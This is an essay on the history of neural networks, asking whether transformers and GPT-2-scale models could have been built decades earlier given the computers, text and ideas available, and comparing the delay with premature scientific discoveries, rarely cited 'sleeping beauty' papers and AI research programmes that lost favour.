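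Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence and kept attention in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their transformer beat the best earlier English–German translation systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, and took much less time to train. akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits the team with finding a particular combination that included several attention calculations side by side, information about word order, normalisation, a training recipe and arithmetic that suited the available chips. The last of the older parts appeared only about a year before the transformer, so researchers were quick to combine the parts once all of them existed.

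### The ancestor of 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber got close to attention much earlier. In his fast-weight networks, as *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes them, one network reads the input and keeps changing the weights of another, which serve as short-term memory. It works like this:

1. For each word, the first network produces a key (a list of numbers that acts as a label) and a value (the content to remember).
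2. It multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the memory.
3. To look something up, it produces a query. The memory returns every stored value, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query.

Suppose the first word has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value 3. The memory is then (5, 3). The query (1, 0) returns 5, and the query (0.8, 0.2) returns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. The result mixes the stored values in proportion to how well their keys match the query, as attention does. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, shows that his networks are equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a simplified kind of transformer.

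The simplification causes errors when keys overlap, though. If a third word has the key (0.7, 0.7) and the value 10, the memory becomes (12, 10), and the query (1, 0) now returns 12 instead of 5. With keys of two numbers, the memory can hold only two words without interference. A standard transformer keeps every key and value separately, and uses an exponential function to exaggerate the differences between good and bad matches. If it has learned to multiply its match scores by ten, the same query returns about 5.2.

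People still argue about the credit. Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* points out that the word never appears in the 1992 paper where Schmidhuber said he had introduced it. akmaier finds the phrase "spotlights of attention" in a 1993 follow-up. For the question of delay, the terminology matters less than how little happened next. A close relative of attention was in print 26 years before the transformer, and it had the advantage of needing only a small, fixed amount of memory. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the field was only waiting for ideas.

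### A language model on a Cray

In 2026 dbrll, the author of the PDP-11 transformer, gave two supercomputers as evidence for his claim that hardware was never the bottleneck.

One was the four-processor Cray X-MP of 1984. He thinks it could have sustained 800 million to a billion FLOP/s and trained a language model with 7 to 10 million parameters in about six months. At the lower speed, six months gives 1.26 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For the larger model, the usual rule allows

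1.26 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (6 × 10 million) = 210 million tokens

and the smaller model could have trained on 300 million, or nearly 400 million at the higher speed. Developers today often aim for about 20 tokens per parameter, so this would have been enough. The claim holds up as arithmetic.

This estimate is optimistic about the engineering. The X-MP's peak speed was only a little over 800 million FLOP/s. DARPA's panels put its speed at 50 million connections per second, or 100 million FLOP/s, though that may have been for a single processor. Main memory held about 8 million numbers, too few for the larger model's weights, so the program would have had to keep fetching them from an attached storage unit. The computer also cost about $15 million. If it lasted five years, a six-month run would have used up $1.5 million of that cost, and the first run would probably have failed.

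dbrll's other example was the Cray T3E of the mid-1990s, which he says could have handled the smallest version of GPT-2. This model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the original GPT of 2018. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A large T3E sustaining 10¹¹ FLOP/s would have needed 2.4 years. With 2.5 billion tokens, the minimum by the 20-token rule, it would have needed seven months. So the T3E could have trained some version of the model, but only if its owners had used it for almost nothing else.

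One way to judge what these models could have done is by how uncertain they would have been about the next token. According to curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, a training run the size of the X-MP's leaves a model about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, and a run the size of the T3E's reduces that to about 30. A model at 100 can produce a plausible phrase but rarely a sensible paragraph. The smallest GPT-2 writes fluent paragraphs that soon wander off the subject.

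Some people think even very small models would have been useful. On an internet forum, a commenter called rahen wrote that a model with 300,000 parameters runs on a Pentium II, a PC chip of the late 1990s, and produces plausible syntax. He suggested using such models to complete code or text as the user types, and perhaps using a few million parameters on a Cray to summarise technical documents. Completion is believable, but summarising isn't, since even the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did it badly. dbrll also estimates that the Cray X-MP would have written 18 to 25 tokens per second. People read about four words per second, so the $15 million computer could have served only about four readers at a time.

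### What would it have read?

In 1984 the standard collection of English text for researchers, the Brown Corpus, had a million words. The X-MP model needed about 150 million (a token is about three quarters of a word). Researchers could have gathered that much from other sources. The Lexis service had offered the full text of court decisions by computer since 1973, and newspapers were already typesetting electronically. In the worst case, typists could have keyed in books. At 60 words a minute, 150 million words takes about 42,000 hours, or $420,000 at $10 an hour, which is less than the computer time would have cost.

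Collections of digital text grew quickly in the 1990s. The British National Corpus of 1994 had 100 million words, and in 1995 the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American distributor of language data, released about 350 million words of news. But the T3E run needed 7.5 billion words. Typing that many would have cost $21 million. Training 16 times on the same news stories is much less useful than training once on 16 times as many stories.

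By the mid-2000s, the web provided enough training text. In 2001 Banko and Brill trained word-choice programs on a billion words. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, and by 2007 it was using up to two trillion words for translation, a few hundred times as much text as is needed to train the smallest GPT-2.

There was also enough text on paper for a good language model before anybody had built an electronic computer. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained only on English print from before 1931. They gathered 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, and think they can get well over a trillion.

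talkie is also a decent test of whether such text is good enough. The team trained an identical model on web pages for comparison. talkie did about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic and worse on knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. It can even write a little Python, a programming language of 1991, when it has some examples to copy. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

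But converting print into usable computer text is difficult. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70%. A team in 1995 would have had worse software and less computing power to make up for the inefficiency. talkie also drew on later knowledge. Some misdated documents got through the filter, so it learned about Roosevelt's New Deal, and its developers used modern language models to train it to hold a conversation.

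The main obstacle was computing power. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, over 600 years. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that computing was the real constraint, and that today's text collections depended on it too, because the web needed millions of people with cheap computers. talkie supports the claim about computing but weakens the one about text, since its training text didn't come from the web.

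### Why a transformer would have looked unimpressive in 1995

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing used in training. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text, then compared how much computing each design needed to reach the same error. At a fairly high error, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as transformers. At a lower error, which took both designs longer runs to reach, they needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

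Almost nothing else tested behaves this way. The improvements made after 2017 helped by nearly the same factor at every size, and ideas of this kind together gave less than a tenfold gain.

The fitted curves also give a rough idea of what researchers would have seen on older machines:

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM: equally likely tokens | Transformer: equally likely tokens | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
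|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s workstation, one month | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 600 | 440 | 2 |
| Cray X-MP, six months | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 180 | 100 | 8 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 58 | 30 | 45 |

Only the middle row falls within the range of the experiments. The others are extrapolations, and the top one could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the top row is about right, a researcher with a workstation would have found that the transformer saved about two weeks out of a month. That would have been useful, but nobody would have guessed from it that the transformer would come to dominate the field. Both models would also have been very bad at writing.

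The gap between LSTMs and transformers might also narrow with better LSTM settings. Gundlach and colleagues say they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs up, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Their estimate of total progress is very sensitive to the slopes of the curves. They put the gain from all the innovations of 2012 to 2023 at about 3,360 times for the largest runs, but changing the difference between the slopes by a quarter moves the estimate to anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000 times, even if the curves stay fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the relevant scale for somebody with an X-MP, the gain is only about 20 times, which is less than Moore's law delivers in ten years.

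Sanderson and colleagues reach a similar view of the transformer in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using the training compute reported in the 2017 paper. One of the best earlier translation systems took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller of two transformers did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, which is 23 times less. Another comparison gives a difference of about 50 times. Both figures probably overstate the transformer's advantage, because both comparisons were with ensembles, groups of networks that translate together, which use a lot of computing for a small improvement. Sanderson and colleagues also cite research on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes. In their own experiments, other methods that they class as compute-dependent made small models worse and had little net effect on larger ones.

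The transformer's other great strength, speed, would not have helped on a workstation. A transformer can process a thousand words at once, but only if the computer can do thousands of calculations at once, and a workstation with a single processor would have had to do them one after another. Comparing every word with every other also takes much more computation as texts get longer. Going from 100 words to 1,000 raises the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million, while an LSTM's work grows only tenfold.

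In 1995, a transformer's main competitor would have been word counting, as the LSTM didn't appear until 1997. A counting program goes through a large text, records how often each word follows each pair of words, and uses the counts to make predictions. It trains in one pass and predicts by looking up the counts. It can't use what it has learned about "dog" to make predictions about "puppy", as a network with word vectors can. But more text partly makes up for this, and a counting program could use all the text there was, while a transformer on the same machine would have had time for only a small sample. This is Gwern's trap again, except that the researcher would already have had the better method, the transformer.

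### How much of the price was ignorance?

The best evidence for dbrll's view is that old models have become much cheaper to train. In 2019, OpenAI spent a week and about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 on 32 Google chips. By January 2026, Andrej Karpathy could spend three hours and $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests, according to figures that Willison (2026) reproduces. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years.

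Cheaper hardware explains part of this. Karpathy used eight H100 chips, which did about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours if they ran at half their peak speed. The original GPT-2 run took between 1 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. So better methods and data cut the computation needed by a factor of roughly 25 to 60, and better hardware and software made each operation cheaper. Karpathy likewise says in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that the gains "come from everywhere".

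Much of the saving came from data, which is a problem for the argument. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the computing needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Their tests were fairly easy and somewhat noisy, but the two figures multiply to 44, which fits Karpathy's result well.

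A time traveller could write down the better training recipes on a few pages, but the training text would be harder to supply. Karpathy's training text comes from FineWeb-edu, a set of web pages that a program chose for their educational value after learning from a large language model's ratings. Building the same dataset in 1995 would have required both the web pages and the language model.

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, gives more general evidence for the importance of ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes gains made without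 better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

Kaplan is well placed to know, and there's no reason to doubt him about the 2020s, but 10²⁶ FLOP is about 50,000 times what GPT-2 took. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward, so it would not have helped a model that could barely finish a sentence.

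As Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the usual measure of progress is how much computing the old method would need to match the new one at the new, larger size. If a method helps more at larger sizes, this measure includes some benefit that is really due to the extra computing. Davidson thinks the error is small when a company compares models a year apart. Over the twenty years from 1997 to 2017, it would be enormous. The transformer counts as a 77-fold improvement with a 2017 computing budget, but perhaps only a twofold improvement on a 1995 workstation.

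### 1995, 2007 and 2013

The table shows how long various machines would have taken to train the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens, and to match the largest GPT-2 using the methods and data of 2026. The times include only the arithmetic. For the large machines, they also assume someone had found a way to divide the work among thousands of processors without losing efficiency.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2's level, methods of 2026 |
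|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP, 1984 | 8 × 10⁸ | 300 years | 1,600 years |
| Cray T3E, mid-1990s | 10¹¹ | 2.4 years | 13 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 10¹² | 3 months | 15 months |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7 hours | 40 hours |
| 1,500 Google machines, 2007 | 4.5 × 10¹² | 19 days | 3 months |
| AlexNet's two chips, 2012 | 10¹² | 3 months | 15 months |

Nobody could have built anything in 1995 that people would recognise as a modern language model. A determined group with a supercomputer could have trained a transformer with a few tens of millions of parameters on all the news text it could get, but the model would have cost millions of dollars and been too slow to use. More was possible than anybody tried, as dbrll says, but dbrll is wrong that only ideas were missing.

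By 2007, computers were fast enough to train GPT-2. The blogger dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, could have trained the largest GPT-2 by its original method in about 41 days. This assumes that training takes 10²¹ FLOP and that the machine runs at its full benchmark speed, so several months is more realistic. Google had the text and was already using comparable amounts of computing for language models that counted words. At 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s each, the 1,500 machines it used for one of these models would have trained the smallest GPT-2 in under three weeks, or perhaps a few months after the losses from dividing the work among them.

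Even so, Google might well have kept using language models based on counts. The smallest GPT-2 takes about 250 million FLOP per token, so one of those machines could have processed about 12 tokens per second, and a translation program of the time had to compare a great many possible phrases for every sentence. Looking up a count takes almost no arithmetic. Finding the transformer design would have been harder still. Fifty trial runs of 19 days add up to more than two and a half years. Nobody was looking for such a design either, because attention was invented to solve a problem in neural translation, and in 2007 hardly anyone was trying to translate with neural networks.

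Researchers in 2013 had enough computing power and text to train a transformer language model. Sixteen chips of the kind used to train AlexNet cost about $8,000 and could have trained the smallest GPT-2 in 11 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports that, according to a simulator from Epoch AI, 2012 chips could have trained even a model on the scale of GPT-4, at a much higher cost. Researchers still lacked the design in 2013, but those working on language assembled it about as fast as one could expect. They had attention by 2014 and the last of the other parts by 2016. With more people or better luck, somebody might have dropped recurrence in 2015 or 2016, and a GPT could have followed a year later.

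## How common are long delays between a discovery and its use?

Long delays are rare when measured by citations. Only about one paper in several thousand goes almost uncited for years and then attracts many citations. Most of the papers behind modern neural networks don't fit this pattern, because other researchers built on them while the field was still small. The early derivations of backpropagation fit it better. Several people later rediscovered the method independently, which suggests that its discovery didn't depend much on any one person.

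### Discoveries ahead of their time

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists discussed the result but did little with it. At a 1950 symposium marking 50 years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to it, and he doubted that Avery's DNA was pure. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent (1972) used the case to define a discovery as premature, or "ahead of its time", if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

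In 1944 most chemists thought that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and a molecule like that can't carry a message. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. Then in 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA goes in and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists accepted almost at once that genes are made of DNA. Up to a fifth of the protein could still have entered, so this evidence wasn't obviously stronger than Avery's. But geneticists' idea of DNA had changed since Avery's work, which supports Stent.

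Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance went unused for 35 years, from 1865 to 1900. According to Stent, biologists in 1865 couldn't connect Mendel's hereditary units to anything they knew about anatomy, and they were unfamiliar with his statistical methods. By 1900 they had seen chromosomes divide and had got used to statistics. The usual alternative explanation is that few people read Mendel because he was a monk in a remote monastery. Stent dismisses this, but his definition of a premature discovery fits Avery's work better than Mendel's, because geneticists had read Avery, while hardly anyone mentioned Mendel.

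Critics also disputed the Avery case, for example in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery*. One problem with calling the discovery premature is that Chargaff later said he took up DNA because of Avery's paper. So at least one person could build on the discovery, and Chargaff's work did much to make it acceptable to others.

Another worry is that "premature" may just mean "ignored". Stent answered that his test also works on current claims, before anyone knows how they will turn out. His example was a series of experiments in which untrained animals seemed to acquire a memory from an extract of trained animals' tissue. Few neurophysiologists checked them, because nothing known about the brain could explain such a result. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, so ignoring them was probably right. For decades, other chemists rejected Michael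 Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to surfaces, yet he still thought that scientists must usually disregard evidence against the accepted view, in the hope that it will turn out to be false or irrelevant.

*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collects responses to Stent's idea from scientists and historians. It lists Polanyi's theory among its "Disputable Cases", along with Barbara McClintock's work on maize. McClintock found that some genes can move along a chromosome, and people often describe her as decades ahead of her time. The historian Nathaniel Comfort asks whether hers was a premature discovery or a "stillborn theory". He argues that geneticists accepted the moving genes fairly early but rejected her theory that these genes control how an organism develops. Stories of neglected discoveries often merge a correct finding with a doubtful theory in this way.

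### Counting sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years before it suddenly attracts many citations. Van Raan (2004) introduced the term in *Sleeping Beauties in science* and counted such papers. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then got more than 20 citations over the next four years. Allowing up to two citations a year in the quiet period adds 311 papers.

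Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, found 60 cases of delayed recognition among 450,000 papers from 1980, or about one in 7,500. Papers that are ignored at first also have a poor chance of catching on later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years, only 52 averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years.

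All these counts depend on where one draws the lines. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this by giving every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B. It compares the paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year. If cₜ is the number of citations at age t, and the peak comes at age m, then

line at age t = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m

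B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (line − cₜ) ÷ (cₜ, or 1 if cₜ is zero)

Suppose a paper peaks at 10 citations at age 5:

| Age | Citations | Line | (Line − citations) ÷ citations, or ÷ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column adds up to B = 13. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores zero, and one that gets most of its citations early has a negative score. If nobody cites a paper before its peak, the formula reduces to B = cₘ × (m − 1)/2.

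Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers. The scores show no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations rose sharply starting in 2002. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and about 318 puts it in the top 1,000.

Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* concludes from this that sleeping beauties are at least 100 times more common than van Raan thought. That comparison is misleading, because Ke and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as a sleeping beauty. A paper with no citations before age 8 and ten citations at age 8 scores 35, enough for the top 1%, but most people wouldn't call it a great discovery that had been overlooked.

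Luck explains some of the milder cases. In *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* (2005), Burrell modeled citations as arriving at random and found that this produces moderate sleeping beauties but not extreme ones. Ke and colleagues got a similar result by shuffling citations among physics papers. The highest score after shuffling was 30, while one paper scored 1,722 with its actual citations.

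Physics, chemistry and mathematics have the most extreme cases. Papers in famous journals can also face long delays, since the category that includes *Nature* and *Science* ranks third. The eventual readers were often in another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations come from other disciplines.

*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) found 5,086 sleeping beauties among 178,383 computer science papers with at least 20 citations. About 0.7% of all papers on algorithms and theory were sleeping beauties, but only 0.2% of those on artificial intelligence or machine learning. The citation data in both studies stop in 2011, the year before AlexNet, so neither study could detect neural network papers that became widely cited only after AlexNet.

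Citations are also a poor record of use. The top 15 papers in Ke and colleagues' list include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper introducing principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements in a few numbers. Its citations rose sharply in 2002, but by then people had been using the method for decades without citing Pearson, so its "sleep" reflects citation habits more than neglect.

### Which neural network papers did people overlook?

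An idea can go unused for a long time because nobody can connect it to accepted knowledge, nobody has the means to use it, or nobody reads it. The four best-known candidates for such a delay among neural network papers had different problems.

| Work | Early reception | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | No effect on neural network research | Nobody in the field read it |
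| Werbos's derivation, 1971–74 | Hardly known until about 1982 | Few people could read it |
| Fukushima's neocognitron, 1979 | Others built on it within ten years | No way to train all its layers together, then cost |
| LSTM, 1997 | A small group kept using and improving it | Cost |

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, worked out the backward calculation central to backpropagation in 1970. The idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park, according to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*. He was not thinking about neural networks. He described the method in a master's thesis in Finnish, and a related English paper followed in 1976. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* concludes that he has "priority but no paternity", meaning he was early but neural network research doesn't descend from his work.

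Stent's definition doesn't fit this case. Linnainmaa's method is the chain rule applied in an efficient order, so connecting it to neural networks takes very few steps. Rosenblatt and Widrow's group had both wanted such a method in the 1960s, and would probably have recognized its use within an afternoon if shown it.

Paul Werbos did see the connection to neural networks. According to the same essay, he developed backpropagation in 1971, but his attempts to publish it all failed until about 1982. After that, many neural network researchers took it up. The delay was partly because few people could read his work, but the discovery was also somewhat premature, given what people accepted at the time. *Perceptrons* had wrongly convinced many people that neural networks were useless, so a better way to train them wouldn't have seemed worth publishing.

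Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron is the ancestor of convolutional networks. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 2019) dates it to 1979 and describes a long series of later improvements. The Franklin Institute did not give Fukushima the Bower Award until 2021 (*Kunihiko Fukushima*, The Franklin Institute), but the late prize doesn't show that his work went unnoticed. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton all trace convolutional networks back to the neocognitron, and LeCun's group was using a similar design to read zip codes in 1989. The neocognitron lacked backpropagation. After LeCun added it, the main limits were computing power and data.

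The LSTM is an imperfect example of a sleeping beauty, because people were using it in the years before it became highly cited. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) tested it only on artificial data in *Long Short-Term Memory*. Around 2000, Schmidhuber's group added the gate that clears the memory cells, and in 2009 an LSTM won contests in reading connected handwriting. By the end of the 2010s, as Schmidhuber told Serious Science, the 1997 paper was getting more citations per year than any other computer science paper of the 20th century. Nature lists it among the ten works cited most by papers published in 2023.

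The beauty coefficient is bad at distinguishing this kind of citation history from real neglect. A hypothetical paper that gets 10 citations in its first year and 41% more each year after that would be getting about 10,000 a year at age 20. Such a paper was never overlooked, and its field simply grew. Yet it would score about 394, high enough for the top 1,000 of Ke and colleagues' 22 million papers. Van Raan would not count it, because 10 citations a year is too many for his quiet period. He calls papers that do well early and keep growing "classics", and the LSTM paper is much closer to a classic.

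Limited computing power best explains the LSTM's slow start. Its inventors could demonstrate its memory on artificial tasks with a workstation of the time, but the tasks that later made it famous required more computing power than they had.

The most premature discovery in this history, in Stent's sense, may be the 1995 finding by LeCun's group that a network that seemed too big for its data still did well on new digits. No famous paper announced it, and nobody could connect it to accepted theory in simple steps. But this case also counts against Stent, because researchers adopted huge networks within a year or two of AlexNet, although theory still couldn't explain why they worked. A large enough practical success can evidently make people accept a discovery before they can connect it to accepted theory.

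### Finding the same thing again

Many people found backpropagation or something very close to it. *Who invented backpropagation?*, an account by Schmidhuber, lists Linnainmaa in 1970, a Soviet group in 1971, Stuart Dreyfus in 1973, Werbos in 1974 and Bert Speelpenning in 1980. The neural network theorist Stephen Grossberg, in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, adds Shun-ichi Amari in 1967 and David Parker in 1982. Both men stand to gain from moving credit away from Hinton, but sources with less at stake agree on the general picture. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of that mathematical technique, says that independent researchers invented backpropagation at various times.

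The dates from people working on neural networks in the 1980s are the most useful for judging what might have happened. David Rumelhart had backpropagation in 1981 or 1982, Parker had it in 1982, and LeCun published a version in 1985. If Rumelhart had worked on something else, the field would probably have got it from Parker about a year later, or from LeCun three or four years later. Popularising it might have taken longer, since LeCun's paper was in French and the 1986 demonstrations did a lot to persuade people. Even so, the delay would have been a few years at most.

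Stent was sceptical of arguments like this. He cited the sociologist Robert Merton, whose studies of multiple discoveries found that they are "rarely, if ever, identical". Stent thought that without James Watson and Francis Crick, the structure of DNA would have emerged in pieces over months or years, with one person finding the double helix and another finding how its units pair. Backpropagation did emerge in pieces. Linnainmaa had the calculation, Werbos saw that it could train neural networks, and Rumelhart's group showed that hidden units trained this way learn useful features. The long list of inventors therefore makes people in 1970 seem closer to the 1986 result than they were. But a few years spent assembling the pieces is short compared with the decades in question.

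Rediscovery can also explain why a sleeping paper often matters less than it seems. Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans that nobody cited for ten years. String theorists then found the same phenomenon independently, and a colleague remembered the old paper only afterwards. Rumelhart's group likewise reinvented backpropagation without knowing the earlier versions. In both cases, the overlooked work could have saved time, but others found the idea without it.

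Similarly, the translation researchers of 2014 would probably have found attention without its 1991 relative. A gap of 23 years between two versions, with hardly any activity in between, suggests that something other than the idea was missing. Many people were more likely ready for an idea if three versions of it appeared within about four years.

When several people make the same discovery at about the same time, it shows that no single person was essential, but not that the discovery couldn't have come much sooner. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg called a discovery that people could have made earlier "postmature". Their example was Lederberg's 1946 finding that bacteria can exchange genes. The necessary methods had existed for decades, but hardly anyone looked because biologists believed that bacteria reproduced only by dividing. Backpropagation fits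 this description better than it fits Stent's. By the mid-1960s the calculus was centuries old, computers could train a small network in minutes, and the problem was well known. Unlike the biologists, Widrow's students were looking for a solution, but they used the wrong kind of unit.

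## What does the comeback say about approaches neglected today?

The comeback of neural networks shows that an approach can lose most of its supporters and still succeed. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a fair estimate must also count the approaches that never recovered, and people rarely tell stories about those.

### The argument from neglect

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, wants more work on hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he writes that AI researchers once tried to bury deep learning "too soon", and that Hinton is just as wrong to do the same to symbolic AI. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (2025), Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues point out that deep learning, like their own work on neuromorphic (brain-like) chips, went through long periods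 of limited success. They think their field is close to its "AlexNet moment".

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to AI safety research. They write that neural networks survived two slumps because a few researchers kept working on them after most of the field had moved on. They want conferences and funders to protect safety work that doesn't yet score well on standard tests.

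Marcus's comparison is the weakest of these. Neural networks lost favour before anybody had trained a large one, while symbolic AI lost favour after decades as the best-funded approach in the field, with backing from programmes such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. An approach that has failed a big test is less promising than one that nobody has tested. The objection is weaker for hybrids, which have been tested much less than symbolic AI.

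In *Headroom for AI development*, machine learning researcher John Langford argues more cautiously that something may displace transformers, since deep learning displaced the established methods in speech recognition and then support vector machines, and transformers displaced convolutional networks. That's plausible, but the history is weak evidence for any particular rival. If 20 approaches compete to replace the transformer and one of them is certain to succeed, their average chance is only 5%. The winner may also be something new, as the transformer was in 2017.

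### The programmes that did not come back

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a lesson from successes without seeing the failures. Someone who interviews only lottery winners will conclude that lottery tickets are a good investment. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, complains that Bitcoin's supporters make this error when they compare Bitcoin with the early internet, and that they only ever make the comparison to excuse failure.

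Lotfi and colleagues accept that all their examples eventually succeeded and that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which ones will matter. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but it gives no reason to expect much from any one approach.

A comparison group needs a rule for what to include. Here, a programme counts if it meets three conditions:

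- Its supporters offered it as a general way to make machines reason or learn.
- It attracted companies, conferences or government money of its own.
- Most AI researchers lost interest in it at some point between 1960 and 2005.

It has recovered if leading AI systems now depend on it. Seven well-known programmes fit, some of them loosely:

| Programme | What became of it | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
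| Neural networks | The basis of nearly all leading AI systems | Yes |
| Expert systems | Businesses still use hand-written rules, mostly as ordinary software | No |
| Cyc | Grew to 30 million rules without becoming generally intelligent | No |
| Logic programming machines | Disappeared, though programmers still use logic languages for a few tasks | No |
| Genetic programming | A small research field, with a recent revival of part of the idea | Partly |
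| Fuzzy logic | Common in controllers for trains and appliances, rare in leading AI systems | No |
| Spiking networks | Active research on special chips, with few products | Not yet |

Genetic programming starts with a random collection of programs, keeps the best, mixes them and makes small changes. Since 2023 Google DeepMind has had some success using language models to propose the changes. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a heater can treat a room as 0.7 warm. Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as brain cells do, are a borderline case of an approach that fell out of favour, because they were never very popular.

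Hierarchical temporal memory, a learning method based on a theory of the brain's cortex, just misses the cut-off. In 2005, the inventor Jeff Hawkins founded a company to develop it. Leading AI systems don't depend on it either.

Cyc is the best example of persistence without success. Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, in rules such as "a daughter is a child". Liu estimates in *Cyc* that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors typed a question to find patients for a study, and Cyc was meant to explain each choice. But Liu finds no evidence that Cyc became generally intelligent.

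### How much should a good sign change the odds?

Suppose a longer list had 20 neglected programmes and two of them recovered. A programme picked at random from the list would have a 10% chance. Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning something more about it, and the effect depends on how much more common that feature is among the recoveries than among the failures. The counts below are invented to show the method:

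| Feature | Recoveries that have it | Failures that have it | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent advocates | 2 of 2 | 15 of 18 | 2 in 17, or 12% |
| Falling price of the main input | 2 of 2 | 9 of 18 | 2 in 11, or 18% |
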